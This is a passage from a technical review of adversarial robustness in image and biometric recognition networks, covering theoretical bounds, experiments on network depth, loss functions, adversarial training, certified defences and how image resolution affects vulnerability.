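Two classes could occupy the same small region, so a small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues show that one does exist if the regions are also far enough apart. In their example, one class lies within 0.1 of a point on a sphere, and its density increases without limit near that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the first class has unlimited density, the bound for the sphere guarantees nothing. A single flat cut separates the two classes robustly. The general result proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no method for finding one.

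Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on images of vegetable seeds, food and the output of ten AI image generators. For each class, they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most to least, and drew the smallest box along those directions that contained every image. The localisation rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d,

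so the volume is e<sup>−λd</sup>. They measured it at four resolutions:

| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | All classes in one box, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| AI-generated | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The first four columns of numbers are averages over classes. For the seeds, the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 of the brightness range at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96, so the volume fell even faster than the condition requires.

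All the images in a dataset share most of this localisation. At 96 pixels, a box around all the seed classes has a rate of 2.31, compared with 2.91 for a single class. Images fill little of the cube because neighbouring pixels are similar. The results therefore support the condition on volume but do not show that the classes are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to test for real images.

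The exact rates are uncertain because the method needs more images than dimensions. A 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values, but each seed class had only 300 photographs, so the box would be flat in most directions and have zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered versions of each seed photograph, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression, to reach at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class.

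With barely more images than dimensions, the shortest sides of the box also come out too short. For independent, normally distributed data, this error would add roughly 0.4 to the rate at 96 pixels and almost nothing at 32. Altered copies are not independent, so the error could be larger, but it would have to be several times as large to explain the whole rise for the seeds, from 0.80 to 2.91.

Even the lowest rates make Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative. A class inside a box of volume e<sup>−λd</sup> must reach a density of at least e<sup>λd</sup> somewhere. With that value for U<sub>c</sub>, the bound is

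1 − e<sup>−d(πγ − λ)</sup> / (2π√(dγ)).

The bound can approach 1 only if γ exceeds λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that is a mean squared change of 0.25, enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle. The changes that fooled the networks were mostly between 0.000001 and 0.0001. For changes that small, the bound is far below zero, so it gives no information about a probability. The change needed to fool the networks still shrank as resolution increased, and this bound cannot explain why.

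### The cost of reaching a chosen target

Impersonation requires one particular wrong answer, whereas most of these theorems concern any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube argument to chosen targets. Suppose every class, however many dimensions there are, receives at least a share V<sub>0</sub> of the cube. A first expansion, of length √(ln(1/V<sub>0</sub>)/π), makes the target's region cover at least half of the cube. A second expansion, of length ε, then reaches nearly all the remaining images, as before. If the second step alone corresponds to a mean squared change γ, the two together need

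γ × (1 + √(ln(1/V<sub>0</sub>) / (πdγ)))².

The added term shrinks as d grows, so choosing the target eventually requires almost no additional change to the input. If 15 classes share the cube equally, the formula gives 2.2 times the mean squared change for the face crop with γ = 0.0001.

In their experiments, which used 10 to 30 classes, attacks aimed at a chosen class needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change, averaged over targets, or a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as long. The ratio mostly fell as the images grew, but for the AI-generated images it rose again at the highest resolution.

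The theorem still assumes a moderate density bound, which the same paper's measurements contradict. Its assumption about V<sub>0</sub> is also doubtful for biometrics. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues justify it by supposing that the number of classes stays fixed as the images get larger. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) similarly describes the earlier results that apply to any classifier as covering a small number of regions, each of non-negligible size. But a recognition system may have to distinguish millions of people, including people enrolled after training.

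The number of people alone would not increase the factor much, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the share. With a million equal shares, the factor would be 4.3. The harder problem is that a verification system accepts only images close to one reference, rather than dividing the cube among the people enrolled, so one person's region could be far smaller than one millionth of the cube. If the share shrinks exponentially as d grows, the increase never disappears.

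If the embeddings of all possible images were spread evenly over the 512-dimensional sphere, about three in 100 billion would fall within the ArcFace threshold used by Yang and colleagues, and the factor would be about 6. The theorem's assumption would then hold, because this share depends on the threshold and the number of embedding dimensions, not on the number of pixels. But noise images are unlikely to produce evenly spread embeddings.

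An iris recognition system, by contrast, accepts only a tiny share of possible codes as a match. Among random codes of 16,384 independent bits, the share within a Hamming distance of 0.35 from a given code is less than e<sup>−737</sup>. A typical random code would need about 2,460 changed bits to match, whereas the number needed to reach a large region is on the order of √16,384 = 128. Real iris codes have correlated bits, so the true share is larger, but the calculation shows why results for large regions may not apply to a system that accepts so few inputs.

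A small region does not always make impersonation harder than dodging, however, as Yang and colleagues' white-box tests of ArcFace showed.

### Do aligned faces and unwrapped irises escape?

The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent ways they vary, while the ambient dimension is the number of input values. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports intrinsic dimension estimates of 13 to 38 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values. A low intrinsic dimension weakens the claim that errors are unavoidable, because the images then fill almost none of the cube of possible inputs and a robust classifier may exist.

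An input dimension far above the data's intrinsic dimension can make an ordinarily trained network more fragile. Haldar and colleagues proved this for networks with two layers of weights that separate two classes, each made up of low-dimensional clusters. Training builds the first layer's weights from the training images, and each cluster has a fixed offset in directions where its images barely vary, so the weights include a component in those directions. On normal images, this component adds a nearly constant amount and does not harm accuracy, but an attacker can alter the output by changing the image in those directions. The required change shrinks as the gap between input and intrinsic dimension grows, and it approaches zero when measured by the largest change to any single input value. Haldar and colleagues conclude that needlessly high resolution makes a network more vulnerable.

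For faces, the closest measurements are of embeddings, not pixels. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of 12 for FaceNet's 128-number embeddings and 16 for SphereFace's 512-number embeddings. When they compressed the SphereFace embeddings to 16 numbers, the genuine accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.1% fell from 71.3% to 59.8% on a difficult set of photographs, so the compression lost some useful information. The face crops themselves probably have a higher intrinsic dimension, because a recognition network is trained to discard variation in lighting, expression and pose.

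Alignment removes about four degrees of freedom in the position, size and tilt of the face, and cropping removes most of the background. The crop still has 37,632 values, so alignment lowers the intrinsic dimension without lowering the ambient one. By Haldar and colleagues' argument, this could make an ordinarily trained network slightly more vulnerable, even though it makes a robust one easier to achieve in principle.

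Pal and colleagues note that earlier work successfully grouped photographs of faces under changing light by treating them as lying near a few low-dimensional flat surfaces. They construct a provably robust classifier for such data but test it on handwritten digits. The classifier would help with faces only if different people's surfaces were far enough apart. Aligning the photographs may reduce that separation, because it puts everyone's eyes, nose and mouth in the same places.

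Unwrapping an iris similarly removes variation in eye position and pupil size, but the rectangle still has 32,768 values. If the original photograph shows the iris at low resolution, interpolation fills in many of those values, which widens the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension. It is unclear how much this affects an iris network without an estimate of the intrinsic dimension of unwrapped irises.

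## Whether network size or training decides robustness

Two face networks with the same layers can differ eightfold in how large an input change they withstand, depending on their training. Differences like this support the view that training matters more than depth or input size. Testing that view requires comparisons that change one factor at a time. For face networks, the RobFR benchmark comes fairly close because it includes groups of networks that share a loss function or an architecture. For general image classifiers, researchers have varied depth and width directly.

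### Fifteen face networks under the same attacks

Yang and colleagues tested four public face networks and eleven others on pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They set each network's threshold to maximize accuracy on ordinary pairs. The table gives the median of the smallest perturbation needed for an attack to succeed, in steps out of 255, using 20 iterations and an l-infinity budget. CosFace, SphereFace and ArcFace each name both a network and its loss function. All three loss functions push different people's embeddings apart by a margin.

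| Network | Architecture | Loss | Weights (millions) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (public) | Inception-ResNet | Triplet | 27.9 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace (public) | 20-layer residual | SphereFace | 28.1 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| CosFace (public) | 20-layer residual | CosFace | 22.7 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace (public) | 50-layer residual, variant | ArcFace | 43.8 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
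| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV1 | CosFace | 1.5 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | CosFace | 1.8 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | CosFace | 2.9 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | CosFace | 3.8 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | CosFace | 40.3 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| CosFace-IR | IResNet50 | CosFace | 43.6 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
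| ArcFace-IR | IResNet50 | ArcFace | 43.6 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| SphereFace-IR | IResNet50 | SphereFace | 43.6 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| AM-IR | IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 43.6 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Softmax-IR | IResNet50 | Plain classification | 43.6 | 1.66 | 1.41 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks with more weights resist attack better. Among the eight networks trained with the CosFace loss, dodging attacks needed the largest perturbations to fool the two largest networks, and impersonation attacks needed the largest perturbations to fool the three largest. The small networks were also the easiest to fool with perturbations computed on another network.

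Results for networks trained with the CosFace loss count against the view that depth makes networks fragile. Dodging required a change of 1.30 steps on the 20-layer network and 1.78 on the 50-layer IResNet50. The difference was much smaller for impersonation, which required 1.00 and 1.09 steps. Goswami and colleagues argued that deep face networks are especially fragile, but they compared these networks with a matcher of unknown design.

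The 20-layer and 50-layer networks may differ in more than depth. The 20-layer network is a public download, so it may have been trained on different data from the 50-layer network. Yang and colleagues also note that input sizes vary between the models. Dividing l2 lengths by √d does not correct for any effect that input dimension has on the network itself.

A network with more layers can have fewer weights. In its standard form, MobileNetV2 has 53 layers, slightly more than ResNet50, but in this benchmark it has one fourteenth of the weights. Dodging took 1.17 steps against MobileNetV2 and 1.59 against ResNet50, so depth cannot explain why ResNet50 was more robust. The number of weights is not a reliable guide to robustness either, since MobileFace has the fewest weights in the benchmark but was harder to dodge than the 20-layer CosFace network, which has 19 times as many.

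### Architecture against loss function

Yang and colleagues also conclude that architecture affects robustness more than the loss function does. Readers can check this conclusion against the paper's results, because eight of the networks share a loss function and five share an architecture.

| Goal | Range across eight architectures, CosFace loss | Range across five losses, IResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
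| Dodging | 1.17 to 1.78 | 1.41 to 1.78 |
| Impersonation | 0.77 to 1.09 | 0.92 to 1.41 |

The claim holds for dodging but not for impersonation, where the choice of loss mattered more. The same reversal occurs with Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, the strongest l2 attack in the benchmark, which searches for the shortest perturbation that crosses the threshold. For impersonation, its medians ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 across architectures and from 0.49 to 0.71 across losses.

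Some of the apparent effect of the loss must come from something else. Yang and colleagues point out that AM-Softmax and the CosFace loss have the same formula. AM-IR and CosFace-IR also share an architecture, yet their dodging values, 1.41 and 1.78, are the lowest and highest in the comparison of losses. The two models may differ in margin size, training data or random starting weights. Their thresholds also differ widely, at squared distances of 1.083 and 1.552.

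These two networks differ by 0.37 steps, about three quarters of the 0.48-step gap between the 20-layer and 50-layer CosFace networks. Training each design several times would show how much of either gap is due to chance. Because the benchmark has only one result per network, it is weak evidence that depth helps, but it gives no sign that depth does much harm.

### One network with four training objectives

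Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition*, trained the same 20-layer network with four different objectives. They used CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, for training and Labeled Faces in the Wild for testing.

Two of the objectives were established ones for face recognition. Centre loss pulls each person's embeddings towards a common point, and SphereFace uses an angular margin. The third, the variational information bottleneck, makes the embedding discard whatever does not help to identify the person. In principle, it maximises

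I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X),

where X is the image, Y the identity, Z the embedding, and I the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises irrelevant detail. In practice, the network outputs a cloud of possible embeddings for each image, and training must keep people distinguishable despite that spread.

Xie and colleagues devised the fourth objective themselves. It combines the bottleneck with embeddings on a sphere and adds adversarial training with one-step perturbations of l2 length 0.1. They then measured the average l2 length of the perturbations that an iterative attack needed for impersonation.

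| Training objective | Equal error rate | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 1.93% | 0.572 |
| Centre loss | 2.00% | 0.612 |
| Information bottleneck | 2.13% | 1.393 |
| Bottleneck, sphere and adversarial training | 1.59% | 4.602 |

The last network withstood eight times as much change as the SphereFace version and was also the most accurate on clean images. Neither depth nor input dimension can explain the difference. Even without adversarial training, the bottleneck network withstood 2.4 times as much change as the SphereFace version.

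However, Xie and colleagues did not test the sphere and the adversarial training separately, so the source of the larger gain is unclear. The ordinary bottleneck's advantage may be specific to faces. On handwritten digits, it was the least robust of the four, with attacks needing an average change of 1.111, compared with 1.299 for SphereFace. Xie and colleagues also used only one kind of attack and did not report the thresholds, so a different attack or false accept rate could change the ratios.

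### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training had a much larger effect in RobFR than any choice of architecture or loss. Yang and colleagues trained the networks on CASIA-WebFace, using a nine-step attack to perturb each image by up to 8/255. One version, TRADES, adds a penalty for changes in the output under attack, so engineers can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness. The benchmark also covers three defences that alter the image before the network receives it. The table compares these methods with the ordinary Softmax-IR network.

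| Method | Clean accuracy | Dodging, l-infinity | Impersonation, l-infinity | Dodging, C&W l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Softmax-IR) | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
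| Adversarial training, four margin losses | 85.0–88.9% | 9.83–9.89 | 10.02–12.69 | 1.43–2.00 |

Every adversarially trained network withstood dodging perturbations at least 5.5 times as large as the best ordinary network did. The best of the eight architectures withstood only 1.5 times as much as the worst. Among adversarially trained networks, the choice of loss hardly affected robustness to dodging, but it still mattered for impersonation, where SphereFace withstood the most.

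Adversarial training made the networks much less accurate on clean pairs. Most ordinary networks had error rates below 1%, but the most accurate adversarially trained one had an error rate of about 9%. Little of this difference comes from the training photographs, because Xie and colleagues' ordinary networks had error rates of about 2% after training on the same dataset. Still, the adversarially trained networks were far more accurate than the adversarially trained entry in the 2025 face recognition competition.

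The protection was also partly specific to the attack used in training. Compared with Softmax-IR, adversarial training increased the median dodging change about sixfold under an l-infinity budget, but only 2.6-fold under the C&W l2 attack.

JPEG compression seemed to help against the l-infinity attack, but the C&W attack needed a slightly smaller perturbation with JPEG than with no defence. Random resizing and padding looked much better, with a C&W result close to that of adversarial training and almost no loss of accuracy. But the random changes also make the attack's gradients unreliable, so an attack that averages over many such changes might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

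More recently, Kilany and Mahfouz attributed the loss of accuracy to distortion of the embedding space. They reported smaller losses with methods that also perturb the network's weights during training or remove noise from its internal features. They warned that modules added to isolate perturbations can overfit to particular attacks.

### Changes that training did not cover

Training against one kind of change gives limited protection against another. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked face networks by adjusting an image generator's internal code to make a face look slightly older or change its pose or accessories, instead of adding faint noise. Training networks on the altered images increased their accuracy under the same kind of attack by up to 28.6% compared with undefended networks. Defences designed for other attacks increased it by at most 6.0%.

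The method also trains on pixel perturbations added to the edited faces. Shapira and colleagues included them because another attack, DiffPrivate, appeared to make visible edits but became much less effective after JPEG compression, so it probably relied partly on invisible noise. Their training raised accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 46.3%, although it did not include that attack. Some of that gain may come from the pixel perturbations rather than the edits.

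Shapira and colleagues applied their adversarial training to two convolutional networks, one with 152 layers, so such training can help even very deep face networks. They tested only 216 genuine pairs from one dataset and 156 from another, so small differences between networks are uncertain.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, dropped the limit on visible change. They generated faces that people would see as someone else but that a recognition system accepts as the target. With a single query of 100 face images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time against Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold.

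Their explanation rests on the finding that people who share an attribute, such as sex, have embeddings near a smaller sphere within the full one. On average, the squared cosine between a random embedding and the nearest point on a k-dimensional smaller sphere is k divided by the number of values in the embedding. With k = 128 and 512 values, the typical cosine is about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Kim and colleagues report that many systems accept angles of up to about 70 degrees. This weakness comes from the embeddings and the acceptance threshold, so training a network to ignore small pixel changes would not necessarily remove it.

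### Guarantees for any architecture

The results so far show only how networks performed against particular attacks. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a given size can change the decision. Randomized smoothing provides such proofs by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the network's most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves the best possible l2 guarantee for this method without assuming anything about the network's architecture or size.

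For noise with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)),

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. Suppose a system compares a photograph with a fixed reference, and accepts 99% of the noisy copies. R is then 2.33σ. If σ is a quarter of the brightness range, R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over a colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, that is about 0.76 steps per value, less than the 1.5 steps that Yang and colleagues' iterative attack typically needed to dodge the ordinary ArcFace network.

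Guaranteeing safety against a change of 8/255 in every input value would require noise with σ about 2.6 times the brightness range, which would hide the face. Larger images do not necessarily make this worse. If a larger image repeats each pixel four times, averaging each group of four copies halves the noise. The image can then tolerate twice the σ, which keeps the guaranteed change per pixel the same.

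*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) applies smoothing directly to embeddings of length one and derives an l2 certificate for general few-shot recognition rather than for faces. It also identifies the amount of computation the certificates require as a problem to solve.

Another approach is to limit how much the network can stretch a disturbance. *LipSim* (2023) uses a network with a stretch factor of at most 1 to measure similarity between general images. If no layer stretches a disturbance, adding layers does not weaken the guarantee. For the earlier genuine ArcFace pair with a cosine of 0.6, a stretch factor of 1 would rule out dodging with any l2 change below 0.30. That is about 0.4/255 per value, far less than a budget of 8/255.

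Researchers have also certified face networks against visible changes instead of pixel noise. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) tested three networks and found that they resisted its attacks well, but few predictions had a certificate covering changes that preserve identity. The missing certificates do not prove the paper's conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the networks, because they show only that the method could not rule out an attack.

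### Adding layers and width to image classifiers

The more controlled experiments on network size used general image classifiers with adversarial training. Most used CIFAR-10 photographs, which are all the same size, so input dimension could not affect the comparisons. The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack can usually change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

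In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the channels of the basic design. Its layers form three stages of five blocks each. The team trained all 125 combinations of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage.

More weights did not reliably make these networks more robust. Some with more than 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed in robustness by up to six percentage points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from the earlier stages or removing the last stage entirely reduced robustness.

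The best version had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. It had 38 layers (two per block plus four others), compared with 34 in the original, but only about half as many weights. The results therefore favour moving layers to earlier stages rather than making the whole network shallow.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also found some support for the depth view. Within each stage, the largest output change per unit of input change grew from block to block, then fell at the start of the next stage, where the network reduces the spatial size of its features. Shortening the last stage made predictions more stable, but shortening the early stages removed too much of the capacity the network needs to classify images correctly.

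A network redesigned with a narrower last stage beat a standard network of similar size by 2.3 percentage points against the 20-step attack, but by only 0.9 points against AutoAttack, a stronger standard test that combines four attacks.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) varied the width of 34-layer networks while keeping the penalty for unstable predictions constant. Wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable. Robust accuracy depends on both, because an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the answer. A network of width 5 had slightly better robust accuracy than one of width 10. Increasing the penalty for wider networks let them make better use of their capacity. Training every network with the same settings can therefore favour the size for which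 those settings were tuned.

### Why studies of depth disagree

In a larger search, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Huang, Lu and colleagues found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width. They trained 343 CIFAR-10 networks with 16 to 70 layers, varying the number of blocks in each stage, and another 512 with different widths. As in the 2021 search, the distribution across stages mattered. The best networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others.

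Huang, Lu and colleagues then fixed the amount of computation and made the networks deeper and narrower. Robust accuracy rose until the ratio of blocks to width multipliers reached about 7:3, then fell quickly. This ratio applies only to their family of networks because blocks and width multipliers are different units.

Two other studies also found an advantage for depth at a fixed network size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared a 46-layer network with a wider 28-layer one that took about as long to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 percentage points higher when both trained only on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 points higher when both also trained on extra photographs. These gains are small, and the baseline network's robust accuracy had standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.25 points across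 ten repeated runs in the two settings.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, found larger differences on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. They deepened a 50-layer network to 83 layers while keeping the number of weights near 26 million. To do this, they changed the number of three-layer blocks in its four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1. Robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 30.4% to 33.3%.

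Training eventually failed when Peng and colleagues made the networks even deeper and narrower. They used a fast form of adversarial training based on a one-step attack, and beyond a certain depth the networks resisted that attack but not stronger ones. The training method, rather than depth itself, may therefore cause this limit.

The studies reached different conclusions partly because they held different things fixed:

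| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Width | Depth and stability penalty | Wider networks are less stable |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | Blocks in each stage | Width and training | Fewer blocks help in the last stage but hurt in earlier ones |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues, first search | Depth or width | The other of the two, and training | No substantial correlation |
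| Huang, Lu and colleagues, second search | Balance of depth and width | Computation | Depth helps up to a point |
| Gowal and colleagues | Balance of depth and width | Approximate size and training time | The deeper network is slightly better |
| Peng and colleagues | Balance of depth and width | About 26 million weights | Depth helps until training fails |

The number of weights in such a network grows roughly in proportion to its depth times the square of its width. Doubling the depth at a fixed number of weights therefore narrows each layer by about 30%, so the gains in the last three rows could come from greater depth, reduced width or both. Adding layers without changing anything else also adds weights, and the effect depends on where the layers go.

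Training made a larger difference than depth in these experiments too. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training data of Gowal and colleagues' 28-layer baseline raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%, a gain about eight times that from the deeper design. The choice of test attack can change measured accuracy even more. One of their networks scored 71.1% against a common iterative attack but 60.6% against a stronger set of attacks, a larger difference than any gain from depth in these studies.

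The type of network seems to matter less for robustness when training and size are similar. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a vision transformer and a convolutional network of similar size were similarly robust when both used the same smooth activation function. Peng and colleagues' own convolutional networks beat adversarially trained transformers of similar size on ImageNet. Shapira and colleagues tested a Swin transformer on faces, but they applied their adversarial training only to convolutional networks, so their tests do not show how much a face transformer would gain from it.

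## Whether higher image resolution makes networks easier to fool

If the square-root law still holds after training, a smaller change to each pixel should be enough to fool a network that receives a larger version of the same image. Researchers have tested this by training general image classifiers on the same pictures at several sizes. Most found that classifiers are easier to fool when the images are larger, but the size of the effect varies widely, and strong adversarial training can remove it.

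### Enlarging small photographs

Copying pixels is the cleanest way to raise the input dimension, because the larger image contains no new information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs this way from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of weights. They spaced out the points each filter uses so that it covered about the same part of the picture at every size. The networks therefore differed mainly in the number of input values, which rose from 3,072 to 196,608.

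After ordinary training, the l1 norm of the input gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and the attack flipped a larger share of decisions as d increased. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.08% of the brightness range, or a fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so the result concerns extremely small perturbations.

On the training images, however, the gradients stopped depending on the input dimension, even without adversarial training. They grew with it only on new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their large initial gradients away from the training data. At 256 pixels, training past the point of lowest test loss could improve accuracy but made the networks much more vulnerable.

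Stronger adversarial training flattened the growth of vulnerability with √d and then eliminated it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. Among networks with the same clean accuracy, those for large images were then about as robust as those for small ones.

Adversarial training also removed the dependence on size when Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits from 28 pixels per side to 56 and 112. The l2 length of the perturbation needed to fool an adversarially trained network doubled each time the side length doubled, so the change per pixel stayed constant, as their theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. In both experiments, ordinary training caused the extra vulnerability from copied pixels, and better training could remove it.

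### Shrinking detailed images

Enlarging an image by copying pixels does not add the detail that a higher-resolution camera would record. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, in 12 broad classes, from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability rose with image size much as before, but adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking every image would therefore have been a worse defence than adversarial training at full resolution.

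Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches at several resolutions, starting from images of 320 by 320 pixels. They averaged the results over 30 training runs, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. Higher resolution made the networks more vulnerable, although the estimated intrinsic dimension of the images did not change. This result fits their argument that a wider gap between input and intrinsic dimension makes ordinary networks fragile, but it fits the square-root law equally well, because raising the resolution increased both the gap and the input dimension.

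### 192 networks from 64 to 400 pixels per side

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest experiment, using their three image datasets (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images). They shrank the originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each dataset and size, they trained four types of network in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, and with JPEG compression or noise removal applied to the input. For each of the resulting 192 networks, they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

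They then compared the most robust network at each image size. As the size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the network fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated images.

The square-root law gives a figure to compare these with. Let M be the margin, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and let g be the gradient of that lead. To first order, the shortest perturbation that flips the decision has an l2 length of M/‖g‖<sub>2</sub>. Squaring this and dividing by d gives the mean squared change,

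γ = M² / (d × ‖g‖<sub>2</sub>²).

If neither the margin nor the l2 norm of the gradient depends on d, then γ falls in proportion to 1/d. The input dimension rises from 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 to 400 × 400 × 3 = 480,000, so the expected fall is

480,000 / 12,288 ≈ 39.

The typical change per value is the square root of γ, so it should fall by a factor of √39, or about 6.25, which is the ratio of the images' side lengths.

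All three measured falls are smaller than the law predicts. In the food experiment, the typical change per value dropped from 4.5 steps out of 255 to 1.9, not to the predicted 0.7. The l2 length of the perturbation rose from 2.0 to 5.2 instead of staying constant. By the formula, either the margin grew with resolution or the gradient shrank.

Both explanations are plausible. The networks for larger images were generally more accurate, which may reflect wider margins. The gradient may have shrunk because ResNet50, the most robust food network at every size, ends by averaging its features over all positions in a grid, which is 2 by 2 for the smallest images and 13 by 13 for the largest. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem on average pooling, averaging over 169 positions instead of 4 makes an untrained network's gradient 6.5 times smaller. If the margin did not change, that would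 cancel the whole effect of resolution. The measured fall lies between this case and the 39-fold one.

The comparison of the best networks also hides large differences between designs. The table gives the factor by which each listed network's mean squared change fell as image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, calculated from the published values.

| Network | Food, undefended | Food, adversarial training | AI-generated, undefended | AI-generated, adversarial training |
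|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet50 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 132 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8.4 | 23 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26 | 26 |

The 15-fold fall for the seeds compares two network designs, because an adversarially trained EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet50 was the most robust at the larger sizes. The EfficientNet's own value fell by a factor of 30, and the ResNet50's by a factor of 5.6.

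On the food and AI-generated images, all 32 combinations of network and defence were fooled by a smaller change at 400 pixels than at 64. The size of the fall depends heavily on the network and the task. A fall by a factor of more than 39 means that the gradient grew or the margin shrank, and this happened only with AI-generated images, where the task is to identify the generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when classification relies on weak cues. A network would need large gradients to pick up faint patterns in the fine detail.

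Adversarial training had removed the dependence on size for the enlarged photographs and digits, but it did not do so here, and the training method may explain why. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could compare networks trained with the same change per value at every size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as it fooled the network, so networks that were easier to fool trained on smaller perturbations. The adversarial training was therefore probably weaker at high resolution.

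They also did not adjust the filters to the image size. A filter of a given pixel size covers a much smaller part of the object at 400 pixels than at 64, so these networks differed in more than input dimension.

### A network whose input size never changes

The CLIP rows are the most revealing because CLIP's depth, weights and input dimension were the same at every resolution. CLIP is an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. Their software resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before it reached the encoder, which therefore always received 150,528 values. Yet as image resolution rose, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version fell by a factor of 6.5 for food, 10 for seeds and 26 for AI-generated images.

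The paper does not state whether the attack altered the image before or after resizing. If the attack came after resizing, the attacker always controlled the same 150,528 values. The fall would then have to come from differences in sharpness, since images enlarged from 64 pixels are blurred and those reduced from 400 are sharp, or from the separate classifiers. If the attack came before resizing, the attacker controlled 12,288 values in the smallest images and 480,000 in the largest. The encoder's own input dimension cannot explain the fall in either case.

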